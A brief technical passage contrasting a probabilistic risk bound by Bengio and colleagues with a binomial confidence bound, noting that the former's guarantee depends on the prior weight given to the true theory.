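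In the bound of Bengio and colleagues, 1 − δ is a probability over draws of the data, like a confidence level. But a binomial bound keeps its confidence level whatever the risk is, while theirs is guaranteed only if the prior gave the true theory a weight above α/δ, which the data cannot confirm.
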